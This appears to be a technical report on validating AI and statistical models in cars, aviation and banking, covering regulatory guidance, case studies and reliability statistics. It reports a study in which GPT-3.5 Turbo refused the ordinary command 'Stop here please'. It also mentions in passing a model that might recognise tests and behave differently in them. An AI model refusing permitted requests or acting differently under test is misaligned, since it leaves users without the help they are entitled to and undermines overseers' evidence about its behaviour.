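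They propose measuring how often each component fails in each hazardous scenario, simulating the whole car many times with those uncertainties, and examining which components contribute most to the risk. BMW used this approach to develop its system and get it approved for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. This is evidence that the missing step can be done, although it comes from the developer and concerns a narrow operating domain, and the numbers in the published examples are illustrative. A reviewer who sees "99.9% detection rate required" in a supplier's documents should ask for the calculation behind it.

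### Thirty spoken commands to a language model

Some developers now want language models to help control cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tests what this would mean under the automotive standards, using Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns speech into vehicle commands. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes what the driver says, and a language model reads the text and picks a script that operates the car.

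For each of four models, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorway, junction and parking scenarios. They timed the responses and compared each choice with the one made by a simple keyword rule built into Talk2Drive.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT 5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
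| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

A car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres during the fastest model's average delay, and a car at 120 km/h would travel 3.5 kilometres during the longest one. Feakins and colleagues treat delay as an ISO 21448 problem, which fits because nothing has broken. They conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. That goes further than their data, which cover one such model in one configuration and a second they abandoned as too slow. The delays do rule out these set-ups for urgent manoeuvres.

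Feakins and colleagues stress that the scores measure agreement with the keyword rule, not accuracy. The rule maps "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, and all four models matched it. When the driver remarked that the vehicle in front was weird, the rule called for a move to the right, and GPT 5.2 lost a point for adjusting its speed instead, which may well have been safer.

The models' scores are also hard to compare because the researchers spoke the commands again for each model, and Whisper produced different transcripts. Claude received an empty string instead of "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system selected a move to the left. In the GPT 5.2 run, Whisper transcribed a request to leave easily after an event in Welsh, yet the model still selected the expected exit script. These cases show a hazard in the system as a whole, which will act even when speech has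 not been transcribed correctly.

The most striking error was a refusal. Told "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose the stop script. Feakins and colleagues class the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 describes as behaviour in line with human values and with what people intend the system to do. The document gives the subject only a few short sections. They matched its suggested methods to current practice for language models:

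| Method in ISO/PAS 8800 | Type | Equivalent for a language model | Position for a carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Qualitative | Evaluations for harmful abilities or for problems in the car | Either the model's developer or the carmaker can run them |
| Ethical framework | Qualitative | Structured arguments that a use is ethically acceptable | Published frameworks exist |
| Value specification | Qualitative | Standing written instructions to the model | Untested for safety-critical use until someone tests it in context |
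| Reward modelling | Quantitative | Further training on ratings from people or another AI | Expensive, and usually in the hands of the model's developer |
| Robustness testing | Quantitative | Tests of how the model copes with varied inputs | Needs a well-defined task |

None of these methods has a pass mark. A carmaker could handle this refusal more directly by setting an ordinary performance requirement that every clear request to stop must produce a stop within a set time, and testing it with many voices and phrasings. "Value alignment" adds little to that requirement and matters more for requests where people would disagree about the right response.

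Thirty commands are enough to show that a model can fail by refusing to stop, which is worth knowing, but too few to show how often it would. Even if the commands were a random sample of what drivers say, one refusal in 30 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, and a model with no refusals in the test could still refuse more than 9% of the time. The researchers chose the commands themselves, so the uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest. The difference between 17 and 21 matches could easily be chance, and newer models have since replaced all four.

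The experiment belongs to clause 7 of ISO 21448, where developers look for triggering conditions, and Feakins and colleagues present it as a demonstration that the failures exist. It also suggests a design change under clause 8. Since the keyword rule got the stop command right, a developer could have the rule handle that command without ever sending it to the language model.

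## Validating a model the way banks do

Banks had to check models fitted to data long before carmakers did, because a credit score comes from past borrowers' records, not from a written specification. Reviewers examine how the developers built the model (conceptual soundness), compare its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking it in use (ongoing monitoring). The 2011 American guidance, SR 11-7, and its 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, share this structure.

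### A credit-scoring model, part by part

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to decide on personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default within 12 months.

To judge conceptual soundness, reviewers ask why the developers chose the model's inputs, what they assumed, and whether the past borrowers in the data resemble current applicants. They also run the model with altered inputs. If a small rise in income alone makes an applicant look riskier, the developers need to explain why.

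Outcomes analysis often includes a back-test, which compares forecasts with actual results from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. In the invented example below, the bank grouped 10,000 new loans by estimated risk and counted the defaults a year later. For *n* loans with an estimated default probability *p*, the unsurprising range is

*np* ± 1.96 × √(*np*(1 − *p*))

if the estimates are right and borrowers default independently.

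| Risk band | Loans | Predicted rate | Predicted defaults | Unsurprising range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 28–52 | 38 |
| B | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 45–75 | 66 |
| C | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 81–119 | 131 |
| D | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 81–119 | 145 |
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 267–333 | 380 |

The model puts the bands in the right order, since each had a higher default rate than the one before, and a reviewer who tested only the ranking would have passed it. But its probabilities are too low in bands C and D, and the bank had 80 more defaults than it planned for. At $5,000 lost per default, the extra defaults cost it $400,000.

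Real borrowers do not default independently, because a recession hits many of them at once. The true ranges are therefore wider than those in the table, but reviewers still have to find the cause of the extra defaults. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance lists three possible causes: the model leaves out an important factor, it combines the factors wrongly, or the result is chance. If most of the extra defaults came from people whose mortgage payments had just gone up, the model is probably missing a factor.

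Because the full back-test requires a year's wait, the 2011 guidance also recommends early-warning measures. The bank could count missed payments in the first three months. As part of ongoing monitoring, staff also watch for changes in the applicants, products or economy, and track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer ignores the model. If loans that officers approved against the model's advice keep turning out well, the model probably needs revising.

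### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance is much shorter and leaves more to each bank.

| Practice | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the design | Documented theory, generally backed by published research | Theory for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others |
| Repeat review | At least once a year | No fixed interval; timing depends on the model, its purpose and its changes |
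| Use before validation | Possible where, for example, data is lacking, with compensating controls | Possible for an urgent business need, for example, with suitable controls |
| Back-testing | Described in detail | Named as one form of outcomes analysis |
| Overrides | Analysed as part of monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Loss of a supplier's model | Contingency plan | Not mentioned |

The expectation of an annual review was already weakening. The OCC says it told community banks in a 2025 bulletin that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

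The change in the first row matters most for machine learning. Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with thousands of small decision trees fitted to the data. No published theory predicts the resulting formula. A reviewer can now measure how much each input contributes to the scores and compare the scores with those of the old model. These checks are realistic, but they provide weaker assurance than a good theory would. Interpretability measures show which inputs the model relies on, but they don't show whether the pattern will last. Two models that agree may also have the same flaw. The 2011 guidance warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort", but the 2026 text has no such warning.

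### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The trades were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. The bank published its investigation in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published another that March. Both covered the office's value-at-risk (VaR) model, an ordinary statistical model of the kind the 2011 guidance uses to illustrate back-testing.

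VaR estimates a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, in this case on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office was over its VaR limit of $95 million. It then switched to a new model, and its VaR for 27 January fell from $132 million to $66 million for the same positions, according to the Senate report.

The bank's investigators found that the new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets that staff filled by copying and pasting data by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended result was 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The mistake tended to halve the apparent volatility, although the investigators could not establish when it was introduced or exactly how much it lowered the VaR.

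JPMorgan's model review group approved the model. The group had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, but accepted a plan to automate it, which the office did not complete. It required only limited back-testing and did not question the results hard enough. The investigators found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the review. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

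The 2011 guidance was in force throughout and addressed these weaknesses. It described spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk, recommended testing an adjusted model alongside the original, and warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. The 2026 text includes none of these three points. The bank's reviewers followed the guidance poorly even when it was in force, so a language model's validation report deserves suspicion when it arrives just as a business unit needs a better number.

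### The inventory and risk across many models

A bank records its models in an inventory. Under the 2011 guidance, each entry covers the model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. The inventory also includes models in development and recently retired ones. The 2026 guidance describes a comprehensive inventory as common practice but does not prescribe its contents, provided that the bank can understand its model risk for each model and in aggregate.

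Aggregate risk can come from shared data as well as from a shared estimate like the car lessor's. If the bank's models for credit scoring, loan pricing and loss forecasting all rely on one credit bureau, and the bureau stops recording a type of debt, all three will underestimate risk at once, even though each passed validation. An inventory that lists each model's inputs lets the bank find the affected models.

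Language models make such sharing more common. A bank might build 100 tools on one supplier's model. If each tool had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of ten or more failing in the same year would be below one in ten million. If the 1% came instead from a fault in the shared model that disabled every tool, there would be a 1% chance of all 100 failing together.

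Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop a mathematical version of this argument for AI agents. In their model, a shared foundation model creates a minimum level of risk that adding more agents cannot lower. Both work for the Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own, they call the paper preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative. Nobody has yet measured how strongly real agents share faults. They advise limiting dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the minimum risk. A bank can do this only if its inventory records the base model and version behind each tool. The inventory could follow the 2011 guidance, which suggests a separate, cross-referenced entry for each variation that needs its own validation.

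### The Wells Fargo mapping

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, but banks that use it still need some way to check it. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked out tests for it under the 2011 guidance in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*. They work at Wells Fargo, though the paper gives their own views. One of their examples is a tool that summarises customers' complaint calls. The table applies each of their tests to that tool and adds a verdict.

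| Test | For the complaint summariser | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Read what researchers have found about the base model's abilities and weaknesses | Replacement evidence for theory |
| Data quality | Sample calls of every kind, check human labels, look for leaks of personal data | Direct counterpart for the bank's data; no counterpart for the supplier's training data |
| Model specification | Justify the instructions, settings and any further training; check that long calls fit | Direct counterpart |
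| Explainability | Trace each fact in a summary to a passage in the call | Replacement evidence for single summaries; no counterpart for the model as a whole |
| Bias and fairness | Compare results across customer groups | Replacement evidence for control over the training data |
| Benchmarking | Compare with a simpler tool that only copies out key sentences | Direct counterpart |
| Performance and replication | Score completeness, accuracy and fluency; rerun the same calls | Replacement evidence for back-testing |
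| Robustness | Add misspellings or synonyms and check that the summary keeps its meaning | Direct counterpart, as a form of sensitivity analysis |
| Weakness detection | Group calls by subject and look for groups with poor scores | Direct counterpart |
| Hallucination | Look for statements that the call does not support | Replacement evidence for a check against one correct output |
| Toxicity | Screen summaries for offensive language | Additional test, since a credit score cannot be rude |
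| Ongoing monitoring | Track errors, failed attempts, new subjects and user feedback | Direct counterpart, with new measures |

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part of validation to establish, because a literature review covers how the base model performed on other people's tasks, and the model's developer may have disclosed little about how it works. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider explaining such a model's overall behaviour much harder than explaining a single output, and think it may require a new idea of what an explanation is.

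They also consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of the base model's training data. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects banks to understand and validate what they buy. A bank that buys a credit score can compensate by running data on its own past borrowers through the model. It can test a language model similarly, and should use its own unpublished calls, because the supplier may have trained the model on any public test. Reviewers can then validate the summariser, with its instructions and settings, but not the base model for every other use. According to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*, British regulators also accept that suppliers withhold proprietary details, but expect banks to obtain enough information to validate their own use.

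Outcomes analysis has a different problem, since a summary predicts nothing and two quite different summaries of one call can both be good. People can score them, but that is expensive, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest automated scoring, including a second language model as judge, with human checks to establish the judge's error rate. The human sample then limits what anyone can conclude. Suppose the judge flags 6% of summaries as containing an invented fact, and staff find that it catches 80% of bad summaries but also flags 3% of good ones. The true rate of bad summaries would be

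(6 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3) = 3.9%

If staff estimated the 3% from only 200 good summaries, the judge's real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%. The rate of bad summaries could then be anything from zero to about 6%. Checking more summaries by hand would narrow that range, but running the judge on another million calls would not.

Some automated checks for invented content also suit this tool better than others. One checks each part of the summary for contradictions with the call transcript. Another has the model write several summaries and treats disagreement among them as a warning. The second check misses any mistake the model makes every time, so the first is better where a transcript exists.

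Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no test results and set no pass marks. They rely on controls outside the model, such as locking the tool to one approved task and having trained staff review each output before anyone acts on it. For the summariser, a bank could also track a real outcome, such as how often staff have to reopen a complaint because the summary left something out.

### Testing the spread of answers

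A credit model gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently because its software usually picks each fragment of text at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely fragments. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) propose validating the whole spread of answers.

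The tester fixes the prompt and settings, runs the prompt many times in fresh sessions, sorts the answers into categories, and records the share in each. The tester then changes the wording or adds information, and measures how far the shares have moved. One measure, total variation distance, halves the sum of the changes in the shares:

*D* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common.

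Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried this on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one experiment, a borrower earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 (40%) of it on debts and had missed no payments. The prompt defined debt payments between 30% and 50% of income as medium risk, so the right answer was medium. They worded the request in five ways, with 100 runs at each of three temperatures. The results depended strongly on the wording, and when the model was wrong, it classified the borrower as high risk. Asking it to review the ratio did not fix the problem.

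With one wording, the model sometimes began with "High risk", worked through the figures and then corrected its answer. It made errors if the testers counted its first answer, but none if they counted its final one. Validation therefore needs to cover the rule for sorting answers too, especially if other software reads only the first line.

These runs show how consistently the model handles one borrower. To estimate how often it would misclassify a bank's customers, testers would also have to vary the borrowers. A few lines of ordinary code would apply the rules correctly every time, and the Wells Fargo benchmarking test should show this before anyone pays for repeated runs.

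In the other experiment, the testers asked the model for the best music album ever. At the lowest temperature, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs and *Abbey Road* in the rest. When the testers added that the user was American, the shares became 36% and 64%, a distance of 0.54. If a lending tool's answers shifted as much with an applicant's nationality, the bank would need to explain why before using it.

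The testers also measured how well a control worked. At the highest temperature, a stated dislike of *The Dark Side of the Moon* cut the album's share of answers from 82% to 4%. When they put that statement in the same prompt as the question, the album did not appear in 300 runs, though its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Repeated runs can easily miss rare answers. With the statement in a separate prompt, going from 50 runs to 300 raised the number of different albums from 7 to 11, and in banking an answer found only in the longer test might be the one that causes trouble.

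The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on a supplier's closed model. A bank can also repeat the runs each month and compare the new shares with the original ones, which may reveal an unannounced update.

### AI under the British and Canadian rules

Britain has taken a broader approach than the United States. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for firms with approval to calculate regulatory capital with their own models. Its five principles apply to any model that informs business decisions, regardless of technology. The Authority defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into "output", which can be qualitative, whereas the American text uses "quantitative estimates". The complaint summariser therefore fits the British definition.

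SS1/23 has few instructions specific to AI. When judging a model's complexity, a firm may consider how easily people can interpret the model and whether its data or design introduces bias. Regulators discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025, according to CMS's *Model risk management AI and ML roundtable meetings*, but the April 2026 amendments did not address it. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), firms with approved internal models must now also assess their stress-testing practices against SS1/23.

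Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods and does not exclude generative AI. The new version takes effect on 1 May 2027 and will apply to insurers as well as banks. Until then, the 2017 version, written for deposit-taking institutions, remains in force, so a Canadian bank that claims to follow E-23 should say which version it follows.

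If a bank used the summariser in all three countries, the American guidance would not cover it, the British statement would cover it if the bank is in scope, and the new Canadian guideline would cover it from May 2027. None of the three documents sets a pass mark for the summariser.

### What banking adds and what it leaves out

Banking's main contribution is the practice of comparing a model with real outcomes for as long as it is in use. A team can satisfy DO-178C without measuring how often its software fails, but a bank with a bad credit model should see the errors in its default data within a year or so. Aviation and automotive engineers could also adopt the model inventory that banks keep. They already look for shared causes of failure within one aircraft or car, but a regulator would need a record covering many companies to count the products that depend on the same pretrained network.

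A lender can learn this way because it can tolerate many errors. It expects some defaults and charges interest to cover them, and it can cap lending while it tests a new model. A carmaker cannot wait for 80 unexpected collisions to learn that its pedestrian detector is badly calibrated. The American guidance also has nothing like a catastrophic rating, which would forbid certain outcomes however profitable the model was on average.

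The definition of harm has also narrowed. In the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), model risk could lead to financial loss, poor decisions or damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 definition refers to "adverse financial consequences". A June 2025 notice on the cover letter to the 2011 guidance records that the Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations.

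Suppose the credit model wrongly turns down a woman who would have repaid her loan. The bank loses a little interest, while she may be unable to repair the car she needs for work. Without the loan, she has no repayment record with the bank, so the back-test leaves her out. Fair-lending law may help her if the model discriminated on a ground such as race or sex, but not if it was simply wrong. Reviewers can recover some of the missing evidence by checking credit bureau records to see whether rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid those loans.

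## Setting failure-rate targets and testing against them

Unlike banks, aircraft and car makers cannot wait for losses to occur, so they start from a tolerable failure rate for the whole system, work out how often the model may be wrong, and test the model against that figure.

### From a system target to a model requirement

Pai sets a failure-rate target for the network that warns a taxiing crew of No Entry signs. The fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed detections. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He calls the result a limit per taxi operation, but after the halving it is a limit per sign.

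The network gets several chances to see each sign. At 30 knots the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If the system first has to detect the sign at 85 metres, about 1.2 seconds remain, and the design uses 12 images. Ordinary code confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the system fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If every image has the same chance *p* of a miss, independently of the others, then

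P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of failure down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore serve a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. The margin is worth having, because at a miss rate of 0.2 the system would fail almost 80 times as often as at 0.1.

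Pai also calculates how much test data the requirement needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) ÷ 2*ε*²

Here *ε* is the tolerable error in the measured miss rate and *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Pai sets *ε* at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and *δ* at one in a thousand. These values require 26,393 independent images.

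Twelve images of one sign, taken within about a second, are far from independent. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, but it never misses the others. Its miss rate per image is 1%, a tenth of what the requirement allows. The system still misses one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, provided that nobody relies on it when verifying them. That argument holds only if the verifiers test the limit per sign directly, on whole approaches to many different signs, because a network can meet the limit per image and still exceed the more important limit per sign. Pai also leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the present requirements more optimistic than they should be.

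### Errors per image and failures per hour

Machine learning engineers count errors per input, while many safety targets are per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a conversion:

*p* = −ln(1 − *P*) ÷ *Kt*

*P* is the acceptable probability of failure during a mission of length *t*, and *K* is the number of inputs per unit of time. A ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second involves 360,000 inputs. If *P* is 10⁻⁹, the software's probability of failure on each input can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

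This formula treats any single wrong output as a system failure, which is too strict for most camera networks. The 99% accurate network in the earlier railway example gets about 360 images wrong every hour. Its accuracy would be the same whether those were isolated errors, which a rule like Pai's six-out-of-twelve would tolerate, or one 36-second stretch in which it got every image wrong.

It is often better to count demands, or occasions when the function has to act, and multiply their rate by the probability of failure per demand. The ISO 21448 shortcut does this with pedestrian encounters. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the system overlooks one obstacle in 1,000, the rate of missed obstacles is 10⁻⁷ per hour. False alarms need a separate target because they happen mostly when there is no obstacle.

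| Unit | One trial | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Per input | One image or prompt | Comparing versions of a model |
| Per demand | One sign, obstacle or emergency | Functions that act only when needed |
| Per hour | One hour of operation | Functions that control something continuously |

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a car's safety monitor to allow or stop a manoeuvre as one trial, however many camera and radar readings went into it. A supplier who counts the readings instead will report many more trials and a much lower error rate.

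### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The test distance for the pedestrian detector under ISO 21448 comes from solving the same equation for distance instead of failure rate.

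If a language model gives no bad answers to 10,000 test prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. That still allows 300 failures a day in a product with a million daily uses. One bad answer in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000, and two to about 6.3.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| One missed sign in 5,000, from Pai's example | 15,000 signs |
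| 10⁻⁵ per hour, for a major failure condition | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour, for a hazardous one | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a catastrophic one | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

Several copies can share the test hours, but a thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need more than 340 years to complete the hours required for the last target. Werling and colleagues say carmakers who rely on road testing alone are caught in an "Approval Trap", because a black-box test of the finished car would take a large fleet many years.

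### The limits of ultra-high reliability testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, looked for ways around these numbers. They took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the last row of the table. A system that just met this target would run 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

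Faster testing helps if inputs are rare. For a function that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. A flight control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at the same speed would be no faster than real operation.

Developers could also fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

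Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates an initial belief. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. For a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run a billion hours without failure.

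A stronger initial belief would reduce the testing needed, but it needs a basis, such as the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if *n* earlier projects all met their reliability targets, the next one has a (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of doing so. After ten successes, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. Even this estimate assumes that the projects are alike and that someone could tell whether the first ten met their targets.

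Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found the basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the simulator and the method of judging outputs could be trusted. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the failure rate that can be demonstrated, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

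Because of this work, some engineers want to stop using probabilities for design faults, since nobody can measure them at the levels that matter. Others cite it to defend DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for relying on disciplined development without a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both. They think a calculation is useful when it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak, and that good practice does not guarantee ultra-high reliability.

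The arithmetic is the same for a neural network as for any other program. Statistical testing can serve as replacement evidence for a modest target like Pai's, which requires a large but conceivable test of 15,000 signs. No one could finish the equivalent test for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### How the bound goes wrong

The figure of 3/*n* holds only if the trials are independent, the test inputs resemble those in use, the model stays the same and the testers recognise every failure.

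It is easy to test a language model with questions that aren't independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions and has a program reword each of them 100 times. If the model gets all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the test contains only 100 independent trials. The limit is then 3%, a hundred times higher than the developer would claim by counting all 10,000 versions.

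A change in the mix of inputs can invalidate the bound even if the model stays the same. Suppose the bank tool that reads incomes from applicants' letters never misreads a typed letter but misreads 1% of handwritten ones. The bank tests it on 10,000 letters, 100 of them handwritten, and finds no errors, which would happen in about 37% of such tests. If the bank later opens branches in an area where more applicants write by hand, the tool's error rate could rise above the bound.

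| | During the test | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of handwritten letters | 1% | 10% |
| True error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Limit from the clean test | 3 in 10,000 | Still quoted as 3 in 10,000 |

The true rate is now more than three times the quoted limit. To correct the limit, the bank can multiply it by the largest factor by which any kind of letter has become more common. Here the factor is ten, so the corrected limit is 30 in 10,000. If letters arrive in a language that was absent from the test, the factor is infinite and the test gives no limit. The bank can make this correction only if it knows which differences between letters matter. Test results would also no longer predict the failure rate in use if the model could recognise a test and behave differently in it.

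*CUBICS* (2026) builds on this idea for machine learning in vehicles, estimating a failure probability for each situation instead of a single overall rate. Engineers can then recombine the estimates when the mix of situations changes. However, each situation needs its own data. To support a limit of 3 in 10,000 for handwritten letters alone, the bank would have to test 10,000 of them.

Any change to the model, including a repair, weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failure shows that it did not. If a team tests a model on 9,000 prompts, finds a failure, corrects the model and then runs the remaining 1,000 prompts without failure, it has only 1,000 failure-free trials of the current version.

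The limit also depends on how reliably the judge of correctness detects failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*. That increase is tolerable, but if the judge always misses one kind of failure, the tests can't set any limit on how often that kind occurs. Sometimes nobody can observe the right answer. For example, when a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how testers can simulate what would have happened otherwise, but they treat the resulting labels as correct in their own calculations.

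They also show why a log should record the type of each failure. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor meets its development target, and a long run without failures raises the assessor's confidence in the required reliability to 95%. The monitor then fails once. If the log records only that it failed, a long enough run without further failures restores the 95% confidence. But if the log records the type of failure, say a missed hazard, the most sceptical assessor with the same stated beliefs can never regain that confidence. That assessor may think that a good monitor practically never misses a hazard, and so conclude from a single miss that this one is bad. Confidence could recover if there were evidence that even good monitors make each type of error at some minimum rate.

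The infinite wait comes from an extreme starting belief, and it does not predict how real assessors would react. Still, it shows that a conservative formula can produce an optimistic answer when the data leave out something important. Recording the type of failure takes little effort compared with repeating the test.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

In Levy and Perl's proposed certification scheme, the authority sets the acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the disturbances the model must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then takes images the model classifies correctly and makes many slightly disturbed copies of each.

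A method called RoMA records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer on each copy. It fits a bell curve to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often a disturbance would change the answer. An extension, gRoMA, averages the estimates over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error. The model passes if the average plus the margin is no higher than *δ*.

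Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency braking system and set *δ* at 10⁻⁹ per hour. They report no measurements from such a system. They say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but give no figure. For a one-sided limit with 99% confidence, the formula is

*n* = ln(100) ÷ 2*δ*²

which comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if every image gets a perfect score. A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years.

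The units do not match either, because the method estimates a probability per disturbed image and the example compares it with a limit per hour. At ten images a second, if an error on a single image counted as a failure, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

A more basic problem is that the developer starts with images the model already gets right. A network that misses 5% of pedestrians outright but gives stable answers for the rest could pass, because the missed pedestrians never enter the calculation. The certificate would show that the network's correct answers are stable, which is useful but doesn't establish a low failure rate.

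Relying on a bell curve is another weakness at such low probabilities. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 scores seldom extends much beyond three. The developer can therefore check the curve's fit only for common scores and has to assume that it also holds for rare ones.

Levy and Perl have some evidence that RoMA's estimates are accurate. On small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. In a test of a language model with typing errors, the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, even though the scores did not follow a bell curve. These results support using RoMA to estimate failure rates of a few per cent, but not rates near 10⁻⁹, because an error of 0.2 percentage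 points is about two million times larger than that.

They also acknowledge that the braking system is a proof of concept, that they exclude inputs outside the agreed conditions, and that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Despite these objections, they are right to separate setting the acceptable risk from testing whether a system meets it. A public authority should decide how much risk is acceptable, and a developer should not choose the pass mark after seeing the score. With a sampling margin of 1% instead of 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives a sample size of about 23,000 images, which a developer could collect.

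### Weighting errors by how often they would occur

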